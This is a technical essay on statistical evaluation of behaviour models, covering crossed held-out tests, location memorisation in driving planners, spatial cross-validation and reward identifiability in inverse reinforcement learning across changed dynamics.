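Suppose the first three scores are −0.60, −0.75 and −0.70. A new map lowers the score by 0.15 nats and a new person lowers it by 0.10, so if these effects add up, the score with both new should be −0.85. A score of −0.95 would mean an extra drop of 0.10. This could happen if the model normally makes up for an unfamiliar map by using the person's habits, and for an unfamiliar person by using other people's solutions to the map.

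The score could also be better than −0.85. For example, the model might have learned that cautious people wait at a particular crosswalk on one map. This pattern stops helping if either the person or the map is new, so adding the drop in score for a new person to the drop for a new map counts the same loss twice.

The score with both new is the noisiest of the four because it has the fewest people, maps and episodes. If people and maps have separate effects on the score, its standard error is roughly

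$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_p^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_m^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n}}$$

where $P$, $M$ and $n$ are the numbers of people, maps and episodes in the cell. The standard deviations $\sigma_p$, $\sigma_m$ and $\sigma_e$ describe differences between people, between maps and between the episodes that remain after allowing for both. With values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4 nats, the standard error is 0.08 when either the map or the person is new and 0.105 when both are. Treating the 80 episodes as independent would give 0.055, about half the correct figure.

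The extra decline in performance can be estimated more precisely than the score. Each group of people and each group of maps appears in two of the four cells, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so their effects nearly cancel. The standard error of the extra decline is about 0.065. Even so, an extra decline of 0.10 would be only about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

The analyst could divide the people into five groups and the maps into five groups, then rotate which pair of groups is held out. This requires fitting 25 models, and each episode is scored once, by a model trained on neither its person nor its map. The standard error of that score would fall to about 0.04, ignoring variation between the fits.

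### A crossed test of eye movements

In *Eyettention II*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran a crossed test on human eye movements, with sentences in place of maps, but they did not infer a reward. They trained a neural network to predict which word a reader will look at next, given the sentence and where the reader has looked so far. The Chinese data have 60 readers and 150 sentences, and the English data have 69 readers and 5,456 sentences.

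The researchers tested the model on new sentences, new readers, and both at once. The scores are log-likelihoods in nats per fixation (a pause of the eyes on a word).

| Test data | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| New sentences, known readers | −1.793 | −2.087 |
| New readers, known sentences | −1.809 | −2.091 |
| New readers and new sentences | −1.793 | −2.056 |

When both the readers and the sentences are new, the scores are no worse than in the other two tests, and on the English data they are better by about 0.03 nats. Novelty is unlikely to have helped, especially as the model had only about 64% of the data to learn from, compared with 80% in the other two tests. The test sets probably differed in difficulty. The first two tests used five-fold cross-validation, which covers all the data, while the third used five random draws of readers and sentences. In the English draws, pairs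 of human readers also had slightly more similar eye movements than in the other two tests, on all four measures of similarity, and these measures don't depend on the model.

Without a score for known readers on known sentences, we can't calculate how much performance drops for a new reader or for a new sentence. The English test of new readers may also partly test new sentences. Half of the sentences each person read were unique to that person, so holding out a reader also holds out those sentences, unless the researchers dropped them.

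The model in the table does not take the reader's identity as input, so a new reader can lower its score only slightly. When Deng and colleagues added this input to another version, its score on new sentences improved by 0.13 nats on the Chinese data and 0.12 on the English. That version would lose this advantage with a new reader. The drop in score for a new person therefore depends on how much the model can learn about individuals, as well as on how much people differ. *Eyettention* (Deng, Reich and colleagues, 2023) had used the same three kinds of split for an earlier version of the model.

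Separate tests for new people and new environments can mislead in the same way. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the choices of 601 people, who each completed some of 12 psychological tasks. They tested it on held-out people and, separately, on held-out tasks. Averaged over the 12 tasks, its log-likelihood was 0.09 nats lower on held-out tasks than on held-out people, which seems to suggest that choices in new tasks are harder to predict.

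But their reference model, which was never trained on this dataset, shows the same drop of 0.09 nats, so the data in the second test were harder to predict. Asano and colleagues' model gains about 0.006 nats over the reference model in both tests. An analyst could make the same check on the road-crossing maps by fixing a simple rule in advance from other data, scoring it in all four cells, and comparing each model's gain over it.

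## New places and changed dynamics: city driving and re-planned rewards

End-to-end driving models turn camera images and a car's current motion directly into a planned path. Researchers usually compare them on NAVSIMv1, a benchmark of recorded scenes from Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found in *Don't Test Where You Trained* that 89.6% of the benchmark's test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. A model may therefore have seen the same junction during training, though with different traffic.

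Their replacement split assigns whole regions of each city to training, validation or testing. Every set still contains all four cities and rare settings such as roundabouts, but the overlap falls to 0.2%.

### Familiar streets

For each scene, the model takes one recorded moment as input and plans the next four seconds. A simulator scores the plan out of 100 for progress, comfort and distance from other road users. The score drops sharply, often to zero, if the car causes a collision or leaves the road.

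Poh and colleagues trained four planners on each split and compared the two versions of each planner on 7,941 scenes that neither version had trained on. DiffusionDrive uses cameras and lidar, while Latent TransFuser (LTF) and DrivoR use only cameras. Ego-MLP receives only the car's own motion, so it cannot recognise a place. The last two columns split the results between places that a training drive in the original split had passed within five metres in the same direction and all other places.

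| Planner | Original split | New split | Change at visited places | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | −4.0 | −0.3 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | −6.9 | −0.7 |
| LTF | 81.0 | 77.2 | −5.0 | +2.8 |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | −1.6 | −0.8 |

The three planners with sensors lose points almost entirely at visited places. This is good evidence that they remember places, because a generally worse training set would have lowered their scores everywhere. (LTF's gain elsewhere comes from about ten drives by one vehicle in Singapore and vanishes without them.)

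The maps that DiffusionDrive produces as a side task show the same pattern. About 65% of the mapped area is hidden from the cameras. When trained on the original split, the model outlined the road almost as accurately on hidden ground (an overlap of 0.65) as on visible ground (0.66). When it was trained on the new split, the overlap was 0.48 on hidden ground and 0.54 on visible ground.

The planners rank in the same order on both splits, but the gaps between their scores change. DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrinks from 6.4 points to 4.2, while DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grows from 5.7 to 8.3. A researcher using only the original split would identify the best planner correctly but misjudge how much a new design helps at new places.

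Poh and colleagues also scored each version on its own split's test set, as in a benchmark. The losses then look much smaller: 2.1 points for DiffusionDrive, 0.3 for LTF and 1.4 for DrivoR. Ego-MLP gains 2.3 points. The new test set was apparently easier for Ego-MLP, which cannot recognise places. As in the comparison of held-out people with held-out tasks, changing the test data can hide the effect of novelty or produce a similar one.

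### A disagreement over Pittsburgh

Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. They removed Pittsburgh from DrivoR's training data and tested the model on Pittsburgh scenes from NAVSIMv2, a later version of the benchmark. The model's score rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so they thought memorised locations were unlikely to explain its performance.

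Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment with DiffusionDrive and LTF on the recorded scenes of NAVSIMv1. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities, while Ego-MLP lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh.

The two experiments used different planners and different scenes. The planner probably isn't the whole explanation, since DrivoR lost 9.1 points at visited places in Pittsburgh under the new split. The scenes may matter more, because NAVSIMv2 adds a second stage with computer-rendered views from positions off the recorded path, where a memory tied to the original camera images may be less useful. Poh and colleagues did not test the rendered scenes, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

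In another experiment, Löwens and colleagues replaced DrivoR's camera input with stored information from up to ten earlier drives within 20 metres. The planner still received its own speed, acceleration and driving command, but no information about current traffic. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras and 72.9 with neither cameras nor stored information. On Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark with longer routes and more interaction with traffic, the same substitution cut its driving score from 61.0 to 34.7. Stored information about a place is therefore most useful in short tests that rarely require the planner to react to other road users.

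### Earlier evidence from map building

Researchers had already found this problem in models that map the road from a car's sensor data. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja, Fu and colleagues, 2023) examined two standard datasets and found that over 80% of the validation and test samples in nuScenes, and over 40% in Argoverse 2, were within five metres of a training sample.

They retrained existing methods on geographically separate splits and scored them out of 100 by mean average precision, which measures how well the predicted lines match the true ones. MapTRv2, one of the best methods, fell from 65.3 to 55.2 on Argoverse 2 and from 72.7 to 26.2 on nuScenes. The ranking of the methods stayed largely the same, as it later did for the driving planners.

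Some conclusions about design did change under the new split. On nuScenes, training MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same drives raised its validation score by 24.9 points under the original split, but by at most 0.7 under the new one. The extra frames mostly helped the model memorise streets that appeared again in the test.

Neither study infers a reward or scores human actions by likelihood. Their results apply to IRL only where the model's inputs identify a place. The ship models receive the vessel's position and the Shanghai taxi model receives the destination, so both could memorise places to some extent. The eight highway features used by Huang and colleagues contain no location, so a reward built on them cannot memorise a particular junction.

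The diagnostic carries over more easily. An analyst can count how many test states lie near a state used for fitting, then fit the reward with and without data from the test region and compare the two fits on the same held-out trips. If the fits differ only at places that other trips visited, the reward or its policy has probably learned those places.

### Spatial blocks

The regions in the new driving split are an example of *spatial blocking*, which divides an area into contiguous blocks and holds out whole blocks at a time. Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017), in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*, explain why ecologists use it. Suppose a lizard spread slowly from one island to its neighbours. Climate also varies gradually across the islands, so a model could use climate to reproduce the pattern of spread even if climate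 had no effect on where the lizard lived. Testing the model on randomly held-out sites would not reveal the mistake, because nearby sites share both climate and history.

Roberts and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated landscapes of 50 by 50 cells. They fitted a random forest to species abundance in each landscape and took the model's error on the other 99 landscapes as the true error. Random splits underestimated this error. Spatial blocks gave much closer estimates, as did testing one cell at a time with a circular buffer around it.

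A buffer as wide as the range of autocorrelation, about ten cells, was enough, but blocks had to be substantially wider than that range, probably because most cells in a smaller block are still close to the training data. In an interior block of 20 by 20 cells, for example, 300 of the 400 cells lie within five cells of the training data.

Blocking by place as well as by individual does not always lower scores further. Roberts and colleagues also modelled where 43 elk chose to go in Alberta. Holding out whole animals gave notably lower scores than holding out random positions. Keeping animals with overlapping home ranges on the same side of the split lowered the scores no further, so for these elk, a new animal was as hard to predict on ground the training animals had used as on new ground.

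### When blocking is too pessimistic

Roberts and colleagues warn that a large block can remove a whole type of environment from the training data. If one block contains all the mountains, the model trains only on lowlands and then has to predict mountain sites, which it may never need to do in actual use. They advise making blocks no larger than necessary and spreading the different conditions across the folds.

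Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, go further and reject the method for judging maps. They used a complete map of forest biomass in part of the Amazon as the truth and fitted a random forest to 500 locations drawn from it. They repeated this 500 times for each of three ways of choosing the locations. Ordinary random folds gave a nearly unbiased estimate of the map's error when the locations were spread across the area, but underestimated it when the locations were clustered. Both spatial methods overestimated the error in every case.

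Wadoux and colleagues used a buffer that excluded all training data within 350 km of each test point, in an area of 928 by 1,642 km. With 500 locations scattered at random, a typical point on the map is about 28 km from the nearest one. The buffered test therefore measured predictions over distances that the finished map would almost never require.

Both results can be right because the two simulations compared their estimates with different true errors. Roberts and colleagues measured error on new landscapes, whereas Wadoux and colleagues measured it across the landscape they had sampled. Rabinowicz and Rosset's condition predicts both results, since the fitted data provide little information about a new landscape but a lot about the areas between sampled points.

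Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, propose choosing folds according to where the model will make predictions. They measure the distance from each prediction location to its nearest data point, then build folds in which test points lie at similar distances from the training data. In an extended version of the Amazon simulation, this gave reliable estimates for random, biased and clustered samples. The estimates were still too optimistic when the prediction area was an entirely new region, because no split of the existing data could reproduce conditions missing from it.

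For driving, the right amount of overlap depends on where the service will operate. If a robotaxi will stay on streets its operator has already recorded, a test with 90% overlap may be close to fair. If the operator wants to expand into a new district, the geographic split is more relevant. If it wants to move to a new city, holding out a whole city is better still.

### Swapping two rooms

Testing in a new district changes the streets but not how the car responds to steering. The road-crossing study also used new maps but kept the rules of movement the same. We cannot tell from such tests whether a reward describes what people want or only what they do to get it under the current dynamics.

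Suppose a person stands at a fork. The left corridor leads to room B and the right one to room A, where the trip ends. One candidate reward gives 1 for reaching room B, and the other gives 1 for turning left. Under either reward, turning left has value 1 and turning right has value 0, so the person turns left with probability $e/(e+1) = 0.73$.

The two rewards fit every possible recording from this environment equally well, so holding out timesteps, trips, days or people cannot distinguish them.

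If the rooms are swapped so that the right corridor leads to B, re-planning with the room reward gives a 0.73 probability of turning right, while the left-turn reward still favours left. The table gives the expected log-likelihood per choice for two kinds of person; chance level is −0.69.

| Person | Room reward | Left-turn reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wants room B | −0.58 | −1.04 |
| Likes turning left | −1.04 | −0.58 |

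Neither reward is the safer choice in general. The recordings from the first layout support both equally, so an analyst who picks one is making an assumption about the person.

### Reward shaping

The two rewards are a small case of *potential-based shaping*. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that a reward can change as follows without changing the optimal policy:

$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

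Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$, the potential, can assign any number to each state. An action that enters a state with high potential gets a bonus, and a deduction from the next action's reward cancels it. In a trip with a definite end, the potential after the end must be zero.

In the corridor task, let $\gamma = 1$ and let the potential be 1 in room B and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the room reward is given when the trip ends in B. Shaping then adds 1 to the left turn into B and subtracts 1 from the final step, which cancels the room reward and leaves only the left-turn reward.

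Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why such a reward can fail when the dynamics change. If the analyst stores the reward as a number for each state and action, the bonus stays attached to the action. When the action starts leading to a different state, the bonus no longer matches that state's potential.

Only some changes to the road network expose this. The altered commute reward, which subtracts 1 from the main road and adds 1 to every road out of the river junction, still gives the same probabilities as the original if the old bridge closes. But if engineers extend the main road so that it reaches work directly in the same 4 minutes, the original reward gives it a probability of 0.92 and the altered one gives 0.82, because drivers no longer pass the junction where the altered reward would add back the 1 it subtracted.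 A road closure, the most common natural experiment in traffic data, may therefore fail to detect shaping that a diversion would reveal.

### What a cloned policy lacks

A cloned policy copies the probability of each action in each state. It has no separate record of what the person wanted, so it cannot compute new values when an action starts leading elsewhere. In the corridor task, it has stored a 0.73 probability of going left and will predict the same after the swap.

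Using the logarithm of the policy as the reward does not help. The rewards are then −0.31 for left and −1.31 for right, and re-planning with them gives a 0.73 probability of left in either layout, because the rooms themselves carry no reward. Fu and colleagues show that the simplest form of adversarial IRL learns this kind of reward, since its output at the optimum equals the log probability of each action under the expert's policy.

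Cloning can still work well in a new place if the dynamics stay the same, and direct imitation had the best likelihood on the new road-crossing maps. According to *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the imitated policy is no longer usable after large changes, but a learned reward can still be used to train a new one.

### Transfer experiments with AIRL

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to separate the reward from the shaping. Its discriminator, the network that tells recorded moves from generated ones, gives each move a probability $D$ of being a recorded one. The log-odds of that probability are

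$$\log\frac{D}{1-D} = f(s,a,s') - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy that generates the moves and

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The term $g$ is the reward to keep, and $h$ accounts for the shaping. Fu and colleagues also allow $g$ to depend on the action, but the version meant for transfer uses only the state. They prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, the dynamics are deterministic, and a further condition on the dynamics holds, then $g$ recovers the reward and $h$ recovers the value function, each up to a constant.

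In the corridor task, $g$ would be 1 in room B and 0 elsewhere, and $h$ would be 1 in B, 0 in A and 1.31 at the fork. For a left turn, $f = 0 + 1 - 1.31 = -0.31$, the same log probability as before. After the swap, the analyst discards $h$ and re-plans with $g$, which correctly predicts that a person who wants room B will turn right.

This works because a state-only reward cannot represent a preference for turning left. If a person did prefer turning left, AIRL would still assign the reward to room B and would score −1.04 after the swap. The assumption that reward depends only on state is more doubtful for human driving than for reaching a goal, because drivers also care about how they accelerate and turn.

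Fu and colleagues trained each simulated expert on a known reward, then gave the algorithm only the expert's demonstrations. They began with randomly generated tasks of 16 states and 4 actions, in which the reward was 1 for any action in one state and 0 everywhere else. The state-only version of the algorithm recovered the true reward, apart from a constant.

For the transfer tests, they learned a reward in one environment, froze it and used it to train a new policy in another environment with significantly different dynamics. The state-only rewards produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. On ordinary imitation tasks, where the dynamics stayed the same, AIRL performed about as well as GAIL, a method that learns a policy without recovering a usable reward. As with the two corridor rewards, a clear difference between the methods appeared only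 after the change.

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reused the same transfer environments, which changed either the agent's own dynamics or its surroundings. The goal stayed the same, and the new policy had no demonstrations from the changed environment. The ship study also trained new agents on frozen rewards, but in the same sea and with the same possible moves.

To run such a test on people, whose true reward is unknown, researchers need recorded choices from the changed environment.

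### Learning from several environments

Recordings from more than one environment can remove the need to assume that rewards depend only on the state. The reward is unidentifiable in a single fixed environment, but Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that an analyst who can choose the dynamics freely needs only a small number of experiments to recover it as fully as theory allows.

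In the corridor task, let $x$ be the person's extra reward for turning left and $y$ the extra reward for room B. The log-odds of turning left are $x + y$ in the original layout and $x - y$ after the swap. The original layout alone gives $x + y = 1$, which any mixture of the two motives can satisfy. If the log-odds after the swap are −1, then $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, so the person wants room B. If they are +1, the person likes turning left, and if they are 0, the two motives are equally strong.

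The general problem has one unknown number per state. For any policy that gives every action some probability, and any function $v$ of the state, the reward

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

produces exactly that policy, where $T$ gives the probability of each next state. A second environment supplies another equation for the same $r$. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that two environments with different dynamics or discount factors typically determine the reward up to a constant.

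Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a condition that an analyst can check before collecting any data. With $|\mathcal S|$ states and actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, two environments identify the reward up to a constant if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_m} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|\mathcal S|-1$$

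where $T^i_a$ is the matrix of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$. There are $2|\mathcal S|$ unknown values, one per state in each environment. A rank of one less means that the equations fix everything except a constant, which does not affect behaviour in the continuing tasks they consider.

Both papers warn that meeting the condition exactly is not enough in practice. Suppose the second corridor layout sends people to the wrong room only 10% of the time. The log-odds of turning left there are $x + 0.8y$, so the two layouts still identify both weights. With 100 recorded choices in each layout, the standard error of $y$ would be about 0.16 with a full swap, but about 1.6 with the 10% version, which is larger than $y$ itself. An analyst who can choose the second environment should pick one in which the candidate rewards predict clearly different behaviour.

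A short list of features can also reduce the ambiguity. In the commute example, no weights on minutes and tolls could subtract 1 from the main road alone, so those features rule out that particular shaping. But a wrong list can exclude the true reward as well.

Some ambiguity about the reward remains no matter how many environments are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove this for tasks with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. If a driver dislikes rain but cannot affect it, the dislike does not influence the driver's choices in a task that never ends, so overlooking the dislike does not make predictions there worse. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a separate condition under which a reward that fits two environments yields an optimal policy in a third, even if the reward remains partly unknown.

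These theorems assume that the same reward applies in every environment, that the analyst knows the policies exactly, and that each expert acts optimally under the local dynamics. People may not meet the last condition just after a change, like the commuter who has not yet discovered the back road. A person who wants room B but does not know that the rooms have swapped would still tend to turn left, and the analyst would conclude that the person likes turning left. Participants therefore need to learn the new layout before the scored trials begin.
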